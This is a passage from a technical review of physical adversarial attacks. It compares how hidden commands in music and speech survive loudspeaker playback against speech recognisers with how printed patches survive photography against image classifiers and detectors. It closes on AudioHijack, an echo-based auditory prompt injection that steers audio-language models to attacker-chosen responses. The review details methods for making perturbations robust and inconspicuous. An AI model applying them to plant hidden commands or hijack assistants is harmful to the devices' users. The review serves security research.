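| Chen and colleagues | DeepSpeech | Measured room responses | 29 positions in an office building | Up to 6 m | 100 per clip and position |

### Commands hidden in music

Kaldi is an open-source toolkit whose recogniser estimates the speech sounds in a recording and then searches for the most likely words. When Yuan and colleagues gave it their altered songs as audio files, it transcribed every word of all 12 commands. The average SNR for each command was between 14 and 18.6 dB.

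To account for playback, the researchers first recorded songs through their own loudspeaker and phone, then used the difference between the recording and the original as noise in the search. A perturbation built that way might work only with the same equipment, so they switched to random noise. They did not simulate echo.

They tested two of the commands both as files and through playback. With a ten-word payment command, the SNR fell from 15.8 dB for the files to 1.7 dB for playback, and with a twelve-word phone call command, it fell from 14.8 to 1.3 dB. Relative to the song, the perturbation for playback had about five times the amplitude, though this factor is approximate because the averages may cover different songs.

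Even at that strength, the success rate depended on the loudspeaker. For the two commands, it was 90% and 96% with a small portable speaker, 82% and 60% with a laptop, and 72% and 70% with a public-address device. Yuan's group define the success rate as the share of a command's words that Kaldi got right, so a rate of 90% on a ten-word command could mean one wrong word in every playback.

The stronger perturbations were much more noticeable. In a survey of 204 people, between 15% and 28% noticed something abnormal in the songs built for direct input, depending on the type of music, compared with an average of 65% for the songs built for playback. About 40% attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or said it was like a radio, only 2.2% blamed the song, and nobody identified a word of the command. The researchers give no figures for unaltered songs, so some listeners may have been reacting to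 the original recordings.

Yakura and Sakuma tested which parts of a simulation matter. For the phrase "hello world", they tried every combination of measured room echoes, random noise, and a filter that confines the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. Only combinations with both the filter and the noise worked through a loudspeaker. Those two alone were enough, but the SNR was about −4 dB, so the perturbation was stronger than the music. Adding the echoes raised the SNR to 9.3 dB over a Bach cello suite and 11.8 dB over a pop song, which cut the perturbation's amplitude to between a fifth and a sixth of its previous level.

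This is consistent with the rule that surviving more transformations takes a larger perturbation, because the perturbation had to survive the meeting room's echo whether or not the search allowed for it. Simulating the echo let the search fit the perturbation to that echo instead of relying on a large general margin. Yuan's group used noise without echo, which may be one reason their perturbations were so strong.

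Yakura and Sakuma also measured how much quieter a perturbation can be if the attacker accepts some failures. The table compares the quietest version that worked in all ten playbacks with the quietest that worked in at least five. Each version had to meet its threshold both through a loudspeaker and over FM radio. The last column gives listener results for the version that worked all ten times, with 25 listeners per clip.

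| Music and target phrase | SNR, ten out of ten | SNR, at least five out of ten | Heard something abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB | 36% |
| Bach, "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB | 56% |
| Bach, "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB | 48% |
| Pop song, "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB | 32% |
| Pop song, "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB | 44% |
| Pop song, "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB | 48% |

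Accepting some failures allowed the perturbation to be 0.4 to 6.1 dB weaker, or 2.6 dB on average. The choice of music and phrase made a larger difference. For every phrase, the pop song needed a weaker perturbation than the cello suite, probably because a singing voice already contains some of the sounds in the phrase.

Listeners commented mostly on sound quality. One compared a clip to "a bad Skype connection or phone call". The share who heard something abnormal follows the SNR only loosely, and with 25 listeners each percentage could be off by nearly 20 points.

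The perfect scores are probably partly due to luck. For each combination of music and phrase, the researchers played up to 500 intermediate versions from the search and reported the quietest that passed. A version that works 90% of the time has about a one in eight chance of passing all twenty playbacks, so with many versions, some will pass by chance. Schönherr and colleagues object that this procedure also requires access to the room while building the attack.

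### What hiding the perturbation costs in a real room

Schönherr's group ran the most direct test of the trade-off, because they attacked Kaldi with and without a masking limit and played both versions in the same laboratory. They also varied how much echo the search simulated, from 512 to 8,192 audio samples, or 32 milliseconds to about half a second at the usual speech recognition rate of 16,000 samples per second.

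The results below are for speech recordings and a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds. The first figure in each cell is without masking and the second is with it.

| Simulated echo | Word error rate | Segmental SNR | Clips transcribed perfectly, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 samples | 42.2% → 70.0% | 7.6 → 11.5 dB | 5 → 0 |
| 1,024 samples | 34.9% → 62.7% | 7.7 → 10.4 dB | 5 → 0 |
| 8,192 samples | 33.3% → 69.6% | 3.2 → 5.5 dB | 2 → 2 |

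Masking improved the segmental SNR by 2 to 4 dB and raised the word error rate by 28 to 36 percentage points. Listeners may hear an improvement larger than 4 dB, because segmental SNR also includes noise that the recording makes inaudible. Schönherr's group report no listening test that checks this.

By segmental SNR alone, masking can look like a poor trade-off. The unmasked attack with the shortest echo was both quieter (7.6 against 5.5 dB) and more accurate (a word error rate of 42.2% against 69.6%) than the masked attack with the longest echo. Their counts of perfect transcripts, five and two out of 20, are too close to separate them clearly.

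The attack generally became less accurate as Schönherr's group moved the loudspeaker from 1 to 6 metres away, using the longest simulated echo. Beyond about 2 metres, the word error rate rose more slowly for the masked version, and at larger distances it fell for the unmasked version.

Without masking, the attack also worked occasionally in three ordinary rooms. The word error rate was 40.0% in a lecture room, 55.3% in a meeting room and 74.0% in an office, and one or two of 20 clips worked perfectly in each. The lecture room had the longest reverberation time and the office the shortest, so reverberation time alone doesn't determine the outcome. The loudspeaker was furthest from the microphone in the office, at 3.7 metres. One clip still worked perfectly with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open.

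Schönherr's group found that an attack built for any room did better than one tailored to the laboratory, the opposite of what they had expected. The general version sampled rooms with sides of 2 to 15 metres and reverberation times of up to a second, while the tailored version sampled only rooms resembling the laboratory. On speech, the general version had the lower word error rate, 42.2% compared with 65.0%. Its rate was also 13 points lower on birdsong and 2 points lower on music.

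They conclude that knowledge of the room is unnecessary and that a general attack is more likely to succeed. The word error rates support this, but the counts of perfect transcripts do not, because each version produced six in total from 60 clips across speech, music and birdsong.

The tailoring was also imperfect, because the laboratory's ceiling is about 2.8 metres high and the tailored version sampled only ceilings of 3 to 5 metres. The search also stops as soon as the perturbation works with one test response. If a narrow range of rooms makes that test easier to pass, the search may stop when the perturbation barely works. However, Ettenhofer and colleagues found that a narrower range of reverberation times helped, so the evidence on tailoring is mixed.

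Schönherr's group point out that two perfect clips out of 20 may be enough, because an attacker needs only one working clip. The attacker can make many and keep the most robust. But identifying that clip requires testing in a real room or a simulation accurate enough to replace it.

### Reaching six metres

Chen and colleagues achieved much higher success rates against DeepSpeech. They started with expectation over transformation, using 370 measured room responses from public collections and none from the test building. This version reliably produced the full target transcript only within about a metre. About 90% of characters were correct at 2 metres, and more than half at 4 metres.

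The researchers concluded that the perturbation depended too closely on the particular rooms and devices in the collections. To correct this, they trained a second network to identify which of 21 environments a recording came from, using the features DeepSpeech computes. The search then changed the perturbation to make this network misidentify the environment, which removed traces of specific environments. A further penalty discouraged perturbations whose transcript changed when the researchers added slight noise. With both changes, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at up to 6 metres.

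A quieter variant uses two more penalties. One makes the perturbation resemble a familiar sound, such as birdsong or soft music. The other keeps it small, so the researchers can set its faintest values to zero, which leaves parts of the recording unaltered. This variant kept a success rate of about 90% only up to 3 metres, while the version without these penalties had about the same rate up to 6 metres. The variant sounds better, however, and on their project page Chen and colleagues give its mel-cepstral distance from the original as 21.1, compared with 25.2 for the 6-metre version.

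The page also lists 22.3 for CommanderSong and 25.1 for Yakura and Sakuma's attack. The success rates beside these figures are harder to compare. CommanderSong's 78% equals the average of the six single-word rates that Yuan's group reported, whereas Metamorph's rate is for whole transcripts.

Chen's group also asked 50 volunteers about the adversarial clips, and in up to 99.5% of cases the volunteers noticed no change in the words. The command was therefore well hidden, but the volunteers may still have heard the added sound, which the researchers had shaped to pass as background.

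Chen's group and Yakura and Sakuma used measured room responses and reached far higher success rates than Schönherr's and Ettenhofer's groups, which used artificial ones. This gap would be expected if the loudspeaker and microphone effects captured in measured responses matter. But the first two groups both attacked DeepSpeech and the other two did not. None of these studies ran the same attack on one recogniser with both kinds of response, so the recogniser could explain part of the gap.

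### Why attacks do better in simulated rooms

Simulations of echo usually leave out the effects of the playback and recording equipment. Chen's group isolated these effects by playing Carlini and Wagner's clips half a metre from four phones in an anechoic chamber, which suppresses echo. The loudspeaker had a nearly flat frequency response, yet every transcript contained errors. Between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, one phone's sensitivity varied by 6 dB, a factor of two in amplitude, and another's by 3 dB.

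Repeating the test in an office at the same distance lowered the share of correct characters only slightly, but at 8 metres the clips never worked. So the devices weaken the attack most at short range, while echo weakens it most further away. Chen's group found that the phones' responses had similar overall shapes, so an attacker can partly compensate for an unknown phone. The echoes at 8 metres varied much more from place to place.

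Many recognisers start a new frame every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, so a recording can line up with the frames in 160 different ways. A simulation that keeps the file and the recording aligned tests only one of them. Protopopov's masked attack did worse when the search left out random time shifts.

Background noise matters most when it resembles speech. Chen's group mixed voices, music and engine noise into adversarial files and fed them directly to the recogniser. When the noise was at least 26 dB below the clip, almost every character was transcribed correctly. With voices, the share of correct characters fell rapidly as the gap narrowed from 26 to 22 dB. Speech 22 dB below the clip is about as strong as a perturbation with an SNR of 22 dB, so an attacker who makes the perturbation quieter probably also needs a quieter room. Metamorph is designed for rooms where the noise is at least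 25 dB below the playback.

An attack can also fail because its search assumed too little echo. Schönherr's group kept the same clips and changed the laboratory's reverberation time:

| Reverberation time | Word error rate, 512-sample echo in the search | Word error rate, 8,192-sample echo in the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% | 33.3% |
| 0.51 s | 68.9% | 42.0% |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% | 68.7% |

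An extra quarter of a second of reverberation made the short-echo attack almost useless. The long-echo version worked better, and at 0.65 seconds it was the only one with any perfect transcripts (two out of 20), but its noise was about 4.4 dB stronger. In the least reverberant setting, the long-echo version had a slightly lower word error rate but fewer perfect transcripts.

These effects also combine unpredictably. *Whispering Under the Eaves* presents AudioShield, which alters people's speech so that eavesdroppers' recognisers transcribe it wrongly. The researchers played protected speech from half a metre away in three places, using three loudspeakers, two recording devices and two recognisers. AudioShield worked in 61% of tests in a bedroom, 91% in a meeting room and 76% outdoors. The bedroom was only 2 dB noisier than the meeting room, but with one loudspeaker, AudioShield worked nine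 or ten times out of ten in the meeting room and between two and six times out of ten in the bedroom, depending on the recording device and recogniser.

### When a stronger perturbation does not help

If an attacker's clip fails in a room, playing it louder helps only against background noise, because the recording and the perturbation get louder together. In a check by Chen's group, changing a clip's overall level left the transcript the same, because recognisers usually adjust for loudness.

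Strengthening only the perturbation changes the ratio, but this also has limits. A digital file has a maximum value, and some of Schönherr's perturbations exceeded it by so much that the researchers had to exclude those clips from the playback tests. A strong perturbation can also fail because it has the wrong structure. In Yakura and Sakuma's experiment, searches without the frequency filter or without noise never produced a working clip. Schönherr's 20 birdsong clips had the strongest perturbations of the three kinds of audio, with a segmental SNR of 1.2 dB, and none of them worked.

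Too much noise can stop a recogniser from responding at all. The AudioShield paper tests its method and three rivals on Google Assistant, Amazon Alexa and Apple Siri. The rivals add one fixed perturbation to whatever the user says, so it has to be strong. In many tests of the rivals, the assistants returned no text, which the paper attributes mainly to noise too strong for them to pick out a voice. Alexa returned no text for any of one rival's ten clips, at any distance.

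An empty transcript is a failure for an attacker who wants a particular command, but it may be a success for someone hiding from an eavesdropper, who then learns nothing. The researchers counted it as a failure because they also wanted the speech to remain usable, and this choice lowers the rivals' scores.

### Changing the sound instead of adding noise

AudioShield converts the speech into the compact internal code of a speech synthesiser, adds the perturbation to that code, and turns the result back into sound. The perturbation comes out as altered speech rather than as noise added to the recording. An SNR would mean little here, because the whole waveform changes.

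AudioShield sounds much better than its three rivals but noticeably worse than ordinary speech. On a five-point quality scale, 49 listeners gave it an average of 2.91 and the rivals between 1.16 and 1.56. An automatic quality predictor, also on a five-point scale, rated AudioShield at 2.45 and ordinary speech at 3.99.

It also worked at least as often as the rival attacks at nearly every distance. From half a metre, it disrupted the transcript for five of ten clips on Google Assistant, three on Alexa and eight on Siri. The researchers played each clip three times and kept the best result, so these figures overstate how often a single playback would work. The task is also easier than making the assistant transcribe a chosen sentence, because an attempt succeeds if at least half the characters are wrong. Room noise can even help an attack. Some of the rivals did better at 20 centimetres than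 at 10, because the assistant understood more of the original words at the shorter distance.

The trade-off remains within AudioShield, which limits how far the code may change. Raising that limit from 0.3 to 0.6, the range tested, improved protection but lowered the predicted quality.

*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* describes an attack that generates new sounds instead of preserving an original recording. If the attacker only needs the sound of a cat, any believable meow will do, so the attack generates new meows and selects one that a sound classifier mistakes for something else, such as a gunshot. It targets systems that label everyday sounds or describe them in words. The researchers did not test it on speech recognition.

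They compared it with a conventional perturbation whose average SNR was about 28 to 32 dB. They built both attacks on four public models that many audio systems reuse, without simulating playback. They then played the clips on a noisy street in Hollywood and inside a parked car, using a desktop studio loudspeaker that costs about $250 a pair. They recorded the clips at close range with a professional microphone and an iPhone 16 Pro.

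After playback, the conventional perturbation still worked against the public models used to build it. This is a much better result at such a high SNR than the speech attacks of 2018 to 2020 achieved. However, making a model assign one chosen label to a whole clip is far easier than making it transcribe a chosen sentence, and the short distance also helped.

The harder test used Audio Flamingo 2, a model that shares no parameters with the four public ones. Given the iPhone recordings, it produced the attacker's chosen label for 18% to 19% of the generated sounds and 1.25% to 11.8% of the perturbed ones. One of the two test collections has 50 kinds of sound and the other has ten, so random guessing would produce that label about 2% of the time on the first and 10% on the second. If the 1.25% comes from the first collection and the 11.8% from the second, the perturbed sounds did no better than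 chance on this model.

Audio Flamingo 2 labelled only 40% to 49% of these sounds correctly even without any attack or playback, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how a more accurate classifier would behave.

The generated sounds have no SNR because there is no original to subtract. They only have to be convincing examples of the right kind of sound. The researchers checked this with software, keeping a clip if at least one of two independent audio models still matched it to the source with 90% confidence. They ran no systematic listening study, so it is unknown how often people would accept one of these meows as a real cat.

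## The same trade-off in printed and photographed images

Faint perturbations also work poorly when printed and photographed. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the photographs to the classifier. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page in ordinary indoor light and computed the perturbations without allowing for the printer or camera.

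"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compares three attacks. The one-step attack calculates once which direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε. The basic iterative attack changes pixels by 1 at a time on the 0–255 scale and recalculates the directions after each step, so its changes are fitted more closely to the model and can be smaller than ε for some pixels. The least-likely-class attack also works in small steps, but it changes the image toward the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

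The destruction rate is the share of perturbed images that the classifier recognised again after they were printed and photographed. The rate is calculated only over images that the classifier recognised before perturbation and got wrong after it. A perturbation that still produces a wrong label counts as surviving, even if the attacker wanted a different label.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
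|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Each rate comes from only about 35 to 80 images, so small differences mean little. But the order of the attacks clearly reverses between the files and the photographs. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack was the most effective on files and the least effective on photographs of the printed images. The classifier recognised 1% of its files and 60% of its photographs, compared with 36% of both for the one-step attack.

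Kurakin and colleagues explain that iterative attacks exploit subtler patterns, which photographing is more likely to destroy. An iterative attack recalculates after every step, so it can tune each pixel to the exact values of the others, and it fails when those values change. The one-step attack doesn't tune pixels this way, so such changes weaken it less.

A further test supports this explanation. The researchers kept only images that the attack had made the classifier misread with at least 80% confidence. At ε = 16, this selection lowered the one-step attack's destruction rate from 12.5% to 5.1% but raised the basic iterative attack's from 40.4% to 60.0%. Iterative adversarial images that fool the classifier with high confidence as digital files may therefore be especially likely to fail once printed and photographed.

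Photographing an image also causes some classification errors by itself, which the destruction rate does not account for. Among the selected images at ε = 2, the classifier recognised 93.1% of the photographs of least-likely-class adversarial images and 92.2% of the photographs of clean ones, so the attack no longer had a measurable effect. For the one-step attack, it recognised 49.5% of the adversarial photographs and 88.9% of the clean ones.

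### How much larger a printed perturbation has to be

Qin and colleagues write that physical attacks on images need more than 16 times as much distortion as digital ones, and cite Kurakin's paper for this. The published paper contains no such measurement. The perturbations photographed for it had ε from 2 to 16, only an eightfold range, and between 39% and 50% of the one-step perturbations survived even at ε = 2. Qin's group may have been comparing ε = 16 with a single step of 8-bit brightness, since they note that a digital attack can work without changing brightness by even one step.

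In the published results, the one-step attack with ε = 2 lowered the classifier's accuracy on image files by 36 percentage points. In photographs, it lowered accuracy by 22 points at ε = 8 and 43 points at ε = 16, compared with clean photographs. As a rough estimate, matching the digital effect in photographs therefore took a perturbation four to eight times as large.

The least-likely-class attack lowered accuracy on image files by 55 points at ε = 2, but on photographs by only 11 points at ε = 16. An attack this subtle could plausibly need an ε more than 16 times larger to have the same effect in photographs, although nobody measured this here. The increase needed depends on the attack and on how often it has to work, and it should be smaller if the attacker allows for printing.

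Kurakin and colleagues stopped at ε = 16 because people perceive such perturbations as slight noise, if at all. But a flat page photographed from straight ahead is an easy case. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues found in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) that full-size printed signs needed "relatively aggressive perturbations" to survive resizing and printing.

### Why the surviving patterns are coarse

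Each pixel of a camera image averages the light from a small area of the print. Suppose a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 from one printed pixel to the next, like a chessboard. If the camera is far enough away that each of its pixels covers a two-by-two block of printed pixels, the perturbation averages to zero. If the chessboard's squares are instead ten printed pixels wide, most camera pixels fall within a single square and record the full +8 or −8.

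Doubling the camera's distance from the object leaves a quarter as many pixels on it, so the squares have to be twice as wide to survive equally well. The software then usually resizes the photograph to the model's input size, which can average the colours of neighbouring pixels again. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) identify this mixing of colours as a neglected cause of failure in printed attacks.

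Strong contrasts between large areas also survive the printer's colour errors and the camera's noise much better than differences of a few colour levels do.

Coarse patterns are harder to conceal because the eye, like a camera, averages away detail too fine for it to resolve. A pattern coarse enough for a distant camera to capture is often coarse enough for a person standing beside the camera to see, and anyone closer to the object sees it more clearly.

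### Penalties for smoothness and printable colours

Attackers commonly add two penalties to the loss function to steer the search towards patterns that survive printing. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(p) = Σ √((p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²), summed over all pixels.

For a single row of pixels, total variation is the sum of all the rises and falls in brightness. A row of 100 pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has a total variation of 99. The total is only 1 if the first 50 pixels are black and the rest white, or if the row fades gradually from black to white. The penalty therefore removes speckle and favours blobs and gradients, but still permits a few large changes in brightness.

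The non-printability score penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. The attacker prints a colour chart and photographs it to list the colours that come out reliably. The score for one pixel is the product of its distances from all the colours on that list, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them. The penalty is the sum of all the pixels' scores. It restricts the pattern to the printer's range of colours, which usually excludes the most vivid colours a screen can show.

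The smoothness and printability penalties don't measure how noticeable a perturbation is. A large black blob on a white sign can satisfy both and still be obvious to people. Morgulis and colleagues therefore added a third penalty on any difference between the red, green and blue parts of the perturbation. This keeps the marks on a black-and-white sign grey, and the researchers think people might mistake them for wear or sun damage.

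The usual measures of size can rate a less noticeable mark as larger than a more noticeable one. For example, lowering only the green channel of a white area by 60 steps makes it pinkish, a change of length 60. Lowering all three channels by 40 steps makes it pale grey, a change of length about 69. The grey mark counts as the larger change, but the pink one looks more out of place on a sign that should have no colour there.

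The evidence that the two standard penalties help is mixed. Bagley and colleagues found that the total-variation penalty made a negligible difference to their patches in digital tests. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, found that it helped slightly and that the printability penalty had little effect at any weight. But they tested in computer-rendered scenes, where no printer could distort the colours, so they could not measure the printability penalty's main benefit.

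### Why attackers moved to patches

A patch is a perturbation confined to one region, with few limits on its pixel values. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the panda example, changing every pixel by 8 steps raises the output about as much as changing a sixteenth of the pixels by 128 steps, assuming the model gives all pixels similar weight. A square patch with sides a quarter as long as the image's would cover that sixteenth.

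Both changes have the same effect in this model, but a change of 128 steps is far larger than the errors introduced by a printer and camera. It is also easier to see, so the attacker tries to make it less noticeable by keeping the area small. A patch is also easier to use, since it can be a sticker on one object and doesn't require changing the background. An opaque patch replaces the pixels underneath, so the attacker doesn't need to know what they were.

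Noise that would disable a faint perturbation can make a patch more effective. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted existing patches into digital images and then added noise. The classifier ResNet-18 gave the attackers' label for 46% of images with the patches alone and 78% with random noise added. The noise probably hides the real object's features more than it hides the patch's strong contrasts.

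The success rate rose much less against the vision transformer, a newer type of network, from 0.7% to 4.1%. This is partly because the patches were optimised against ResNet-18 and two other older networks. However, the success rate against VGG-16, an older network that was not one of those three, rose from 12% to 39%.

### Size, rotation and transparency

A patch still has to be large enough to work. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of size by optimising patches for 100 target labels and pasting each into 512 photographs. The success rate dropped sharply when the patch's side was shorter than about 30% of the image's edge. A square patch of that size covers about 9% of a square image.

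Patches optimised at large sizes and then shrunk also worked better than patches optimised at small sizes and then enlarged. Fendley's group suggest that a large patch depends less on each pixel because it has more of them, so optimisation favours patterns that survive a loss of resolution. Distance favours coarse patterns in printed images in the same way.

For rotation, they widened the range of angles used in the optimisation and tested every patch at all angles. Wider ranges lowered the peak success rate but raised the average. They attribute this to different parts of the patch competing to be effective at different angles, which makes a patch that covers all angles weaker at each one. An attacker who knows the camera will see the patch upright does better with a narrow range.

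The position of the patch mattered less. With patches placed at random in both optimisation and testing, the average success rate was 95% for the 15 easiest target labels, 84% for the middle 15 and 35% for the 15 hardest. For the middle group, placing the same patches over the parts of the photograph that most influenced the classifier raised the rate only to 90%.

Since larger patches work better but are more noticeable, Fendley's group tried making them partly transparent. Each pixel of the altered image is a blend:

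x' = M · p + (1 − M) · x,

where p is the patch, x the original image and M the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). They define obtrusiveness as the average of M over the patch and add its square to the loss function. The search starts with a heavy penalty on opacity and relaxes it in stages as the attack succeeds.

They compared each result with a smaller, solid patch of the same obtrusiveness. Any solid patch would score 1 by their formula, so the comparison must also account for area. For example, a half-transparent patch with sides 45% as long as the image's edge has the same total opacity (opacity times area) as a solid patch with sides 32% as long as the edge.

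On this measure, the larger, semi-transparent patches generally had higher success rates than the solid ones for easy, medium and hard target labels. The paper presents these results as plots, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to determine. The advantage fits the finding on scale, since spreading the same total opacity over a larger area keeps the patch above the size at which success collapses.

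Fendley's group acknowledge that their measure isn't tied to human perception, so it is unknown whether people would find the larger patches less noticeable. A large tinted area could easily attract more attention than a small solid one. The tests were also entirely digital. A half-transparent patch has half the contrast of a solid one, so on a real object it should be more vulnerable to colour errors and noise.

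### Patches under changes of distance and angle

Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches work at a distance by building them from superpixels, irregular areas of a single colour with hard edges. Total variation, by contrast, can leave soft gradients. The search adjusts the superpixels' colours and boundaries together, so the coarse structure contributes to the attack. Simplifying an ordinary patch after it was finished did not help.

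The patches were meant to hide people from a detector called YOLOv2. In digital tests, the researchers scored how well the detector still found people, setting its score without a patch at 100. A patch of random noise lowered the score to 92, an earlier adversarial patch to 25, and the two superpixel patches to 22 and 16. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels were ineffective, which limits how coarse the pattern can be.

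For the physical tests, the researchers displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures of celebrities, so they could switch patches without moving anything else. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres and the viewing angle by up to 45° sideways and 20° vertically. The superpixel patches worked better than the earlier patch at most distances and angles.

All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but there were large jumps in the results between neighbouring distances. When real people carried the patches, most rotations and sideways shifts defeated the attack. A screen also avoids the printer's colour errors, so the cardboard tests are weak evidence of how well printed patches would work.

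Yuan and Zhang studied what happens to a patch after the attacker has printed it and can no longer change it. They attached patches to seven objects, including traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance | Viewing angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | 45° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
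| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| 3 m or more | 24.7% | 20.2% | No figure |

At small angles, the success rate beyond 3 metres was less than half the rate at closer range. The effect of angle was less consistent. Attacks viewed from steep angles almost never worked from under a metre, but they had the highest success rate of all from 1 to 3 metres. The seven objects may have contributed unequally to each combination of distance and angle, which could explain this inconsistency.

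The researchers also rebuilt each scene as a 3D computer model and rendered it from the same camera positions. The overall success rate was 46.0% in the renderings and 45.3% in the photographs, but these rates were close partly because errors cancelled out. At small angles and distances of 3 metres or more, the success rate was 42% in the renderings and 25% in the photographs.

Pasting a flat patch into the picture was much less realistic for steep close-up views, where it predicted a success rate of 60% instead of 0.2%. Digital tests like Fendley's, which rotate and rescale a flat patch, could therefore overestimate how well the patch works from the side.

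In the rendered scenes, patches optimised without EOT almost never worked away from the original viewpoint. Adding changes of perspective, scale and position to the optimisation considerably widened the range of viewpoints at which patches worked, but the largest changes gave no consistent further gain. Adding only blur and noise barely helped. Larger patches had higher success rates, but they also failed at long distances and steep angles.

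One of Yuan and Zhang's results seems to contradict the trade-off. When they penalised the size of the patch's pixel changes, its working range hardly shrank at any of the several penalty strengths they tried. This suggests that some patches are stronger than they need to be, at least when viewpoint is the main obstacle. But the renderings left out printing defects and many of a real camera's effects on the image, which should weaken a low-contrast patch most. Yuan and Zhang also limited their main conclusions to short and medium distances, where the renderings were most reliable.

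### When distance helps the attacker

Results from other tests on people seem to disagree about distance. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its printed patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) also found that attacks weakened at greater distances and steeper angles, because the camera captured the patterns less clearly.

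*AdvSerial* (2026) reports the opposite, with detection getting steadily worse as people walked from 5 to 30 metres away. Distance hurts the detector as well as the pattern, because the person also covers fewer pixels. This helps an attacker who only wants the detector to miss someone, but not one who wants a stop sign classified as something specific, because blurring the sign doesn't produce the chosen label.

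Yuan and Zhang correct for this by subtracting the failure rate without a patch from the failure rate with one. If a detector misses 70% of patched people at some distance but would have missed 50% anyway, the patch accounts for 20 percentage points.

A pattern on clothing must also survive folds and movement. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) reports success rates about 10% lower for people filmed walking in printed shirts than in digital tests. Outdoors, its pattern evaded detection 47% of the time, compared with 17% for an earlier patch printed on the same style of shirt. All these patterns are easy to see, and many later ones are designed to look natural rather than faint.

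### How images differ from sound

Texture hides small changes in an image, much as a loud sound hides quieter ones. The same change is harder to see in gravel or leaves than on a bare wall, so an attacker could in principle work out how much change each part of a picture can hide. Attackers who alter image files rarely need to do this because, as Qin and colleagues note, the smallest pixel change that fools a classifier usually can't be seen.

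Printing removes much of that advantage, and texture can restore only some of it. Many targets, such as traffic signs, have plain surfaces. Where there is fine texture, distance blurs it together with any equally fine perturbation hidden in it. A coarse perturbation survives, but fine texture hides it poorly. Speech keeps more of its ability to hide a perturbation during playback, because a room usually transmits the main speech frequencies well enough for people to understand the words.

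However, blur is easier to plan for than echo because it always removes fine detail first, so the attacker knows to use coarse patterns. The effect of echo varies from room to room, and no equally simple rule protects a sound from it, so audio attackers rely heavily on simulated or measured rooms.

Sounds also add together, so the model still receives the original sound when a second loudspeaker plays a perturbation, and cancelling the original would require almost perfect timing. In an image, an opaque patch can cover the part of the object that the model would have used to recognise it.

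Sound also has no exact counterpart to area. The closest equivalent to a patch is a short burst of noise or a narrow band of frequencies. A loud burst is harder to miss than a sticker in the corner of a scene, which a viewer may never look at. A burst also affects mainly the words near it, so an attacker who wants to replace a whole sentence usually has to alter most of the recording. An image classifier, by contrast, gives the entire picture one label, which a patch in one place can determine.

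Distance also affects patches and audio bursts differently. A patch covers a quarter as many pixels when the camera is twice as far away. Doubling the microphone's distance makes a burst quieter and increases the proportion of echo, but doesn't shorten it.

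## Perturbations people notice but take for something ordinary

A patch or burst of sound strong enough to work through a camera or loudspeaker is often too strong to hide. Many attackers therefore make it look or sound ordinary instead, so that people who notice it see no reason to act. Eykholt's graffiti-like stickers relied on this in 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues tried embedding perturbations in music and birdsong. Newer attacks search for perturbations that both fool the model and seem ordinary.

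### What replaces closeness to the original

An imperceptible attack has to keep x' within ε of the original, x, but a plausible one can instead stay close to something else that people would accept in that setting.

The attacker might start from an ordinary sound or picture, such as a ringtone or a sticker design, and limit how far x' departs from it. The attacker might also alter the original in an ordinary way, such as by adding echo, and keep x' close to the result. For images, another option is a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic picture. The search then adjusts z instead of the pixels, so every candidate G(z) looks like a picture of something. Hu and colleagues used natural-looking patches of this kind against object detectors in 2021.

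All these disguises allow changes that are very large by the usual measures. A flower sticker on a white wall changes many pixels by more than 100 on the 0–255 scale, and its large shapes and strong contrasts survive printing well.

Making a patch look like something ordinary restricts the attacker to very few of the possible patterns, and the most effective one is unlikely to be among them. For a given area and contrast, the best natural-looking patch can be at most as effective as the best unrestricted one.

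The formula from Fawzi and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much larger a change must be when an attacker can only alter the picture through a generator. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Suppose the generator has 100 adjustable numbers and each changes the picture in a random direction. To fool a linear classifier, the change must be about 39 times longer than an unrestricted one, which is √(150,000/100). If one step per pixel was enough before, the attacker now needs about 39. Noise of that size would be obvious, but two ordinary pictures easily differ by that much. Real generators don't move in random directions, so the true factor could be much smaller or larger.

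### Echo as a disguise

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack on models that take in sound and answer in words. The attack altered recordings so that 13 such models gave responses the attacker had chosen, whatever the user asked. Average success rates were between 79% and 96%, depending on the kind of response.

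AudioHijack doesn't add noise to the recording. It convolves the recording with short, adjustable echoes, which the search starts from the impulse response of a real room, r₀. The penalty is

‖x' − x * r₀‖,

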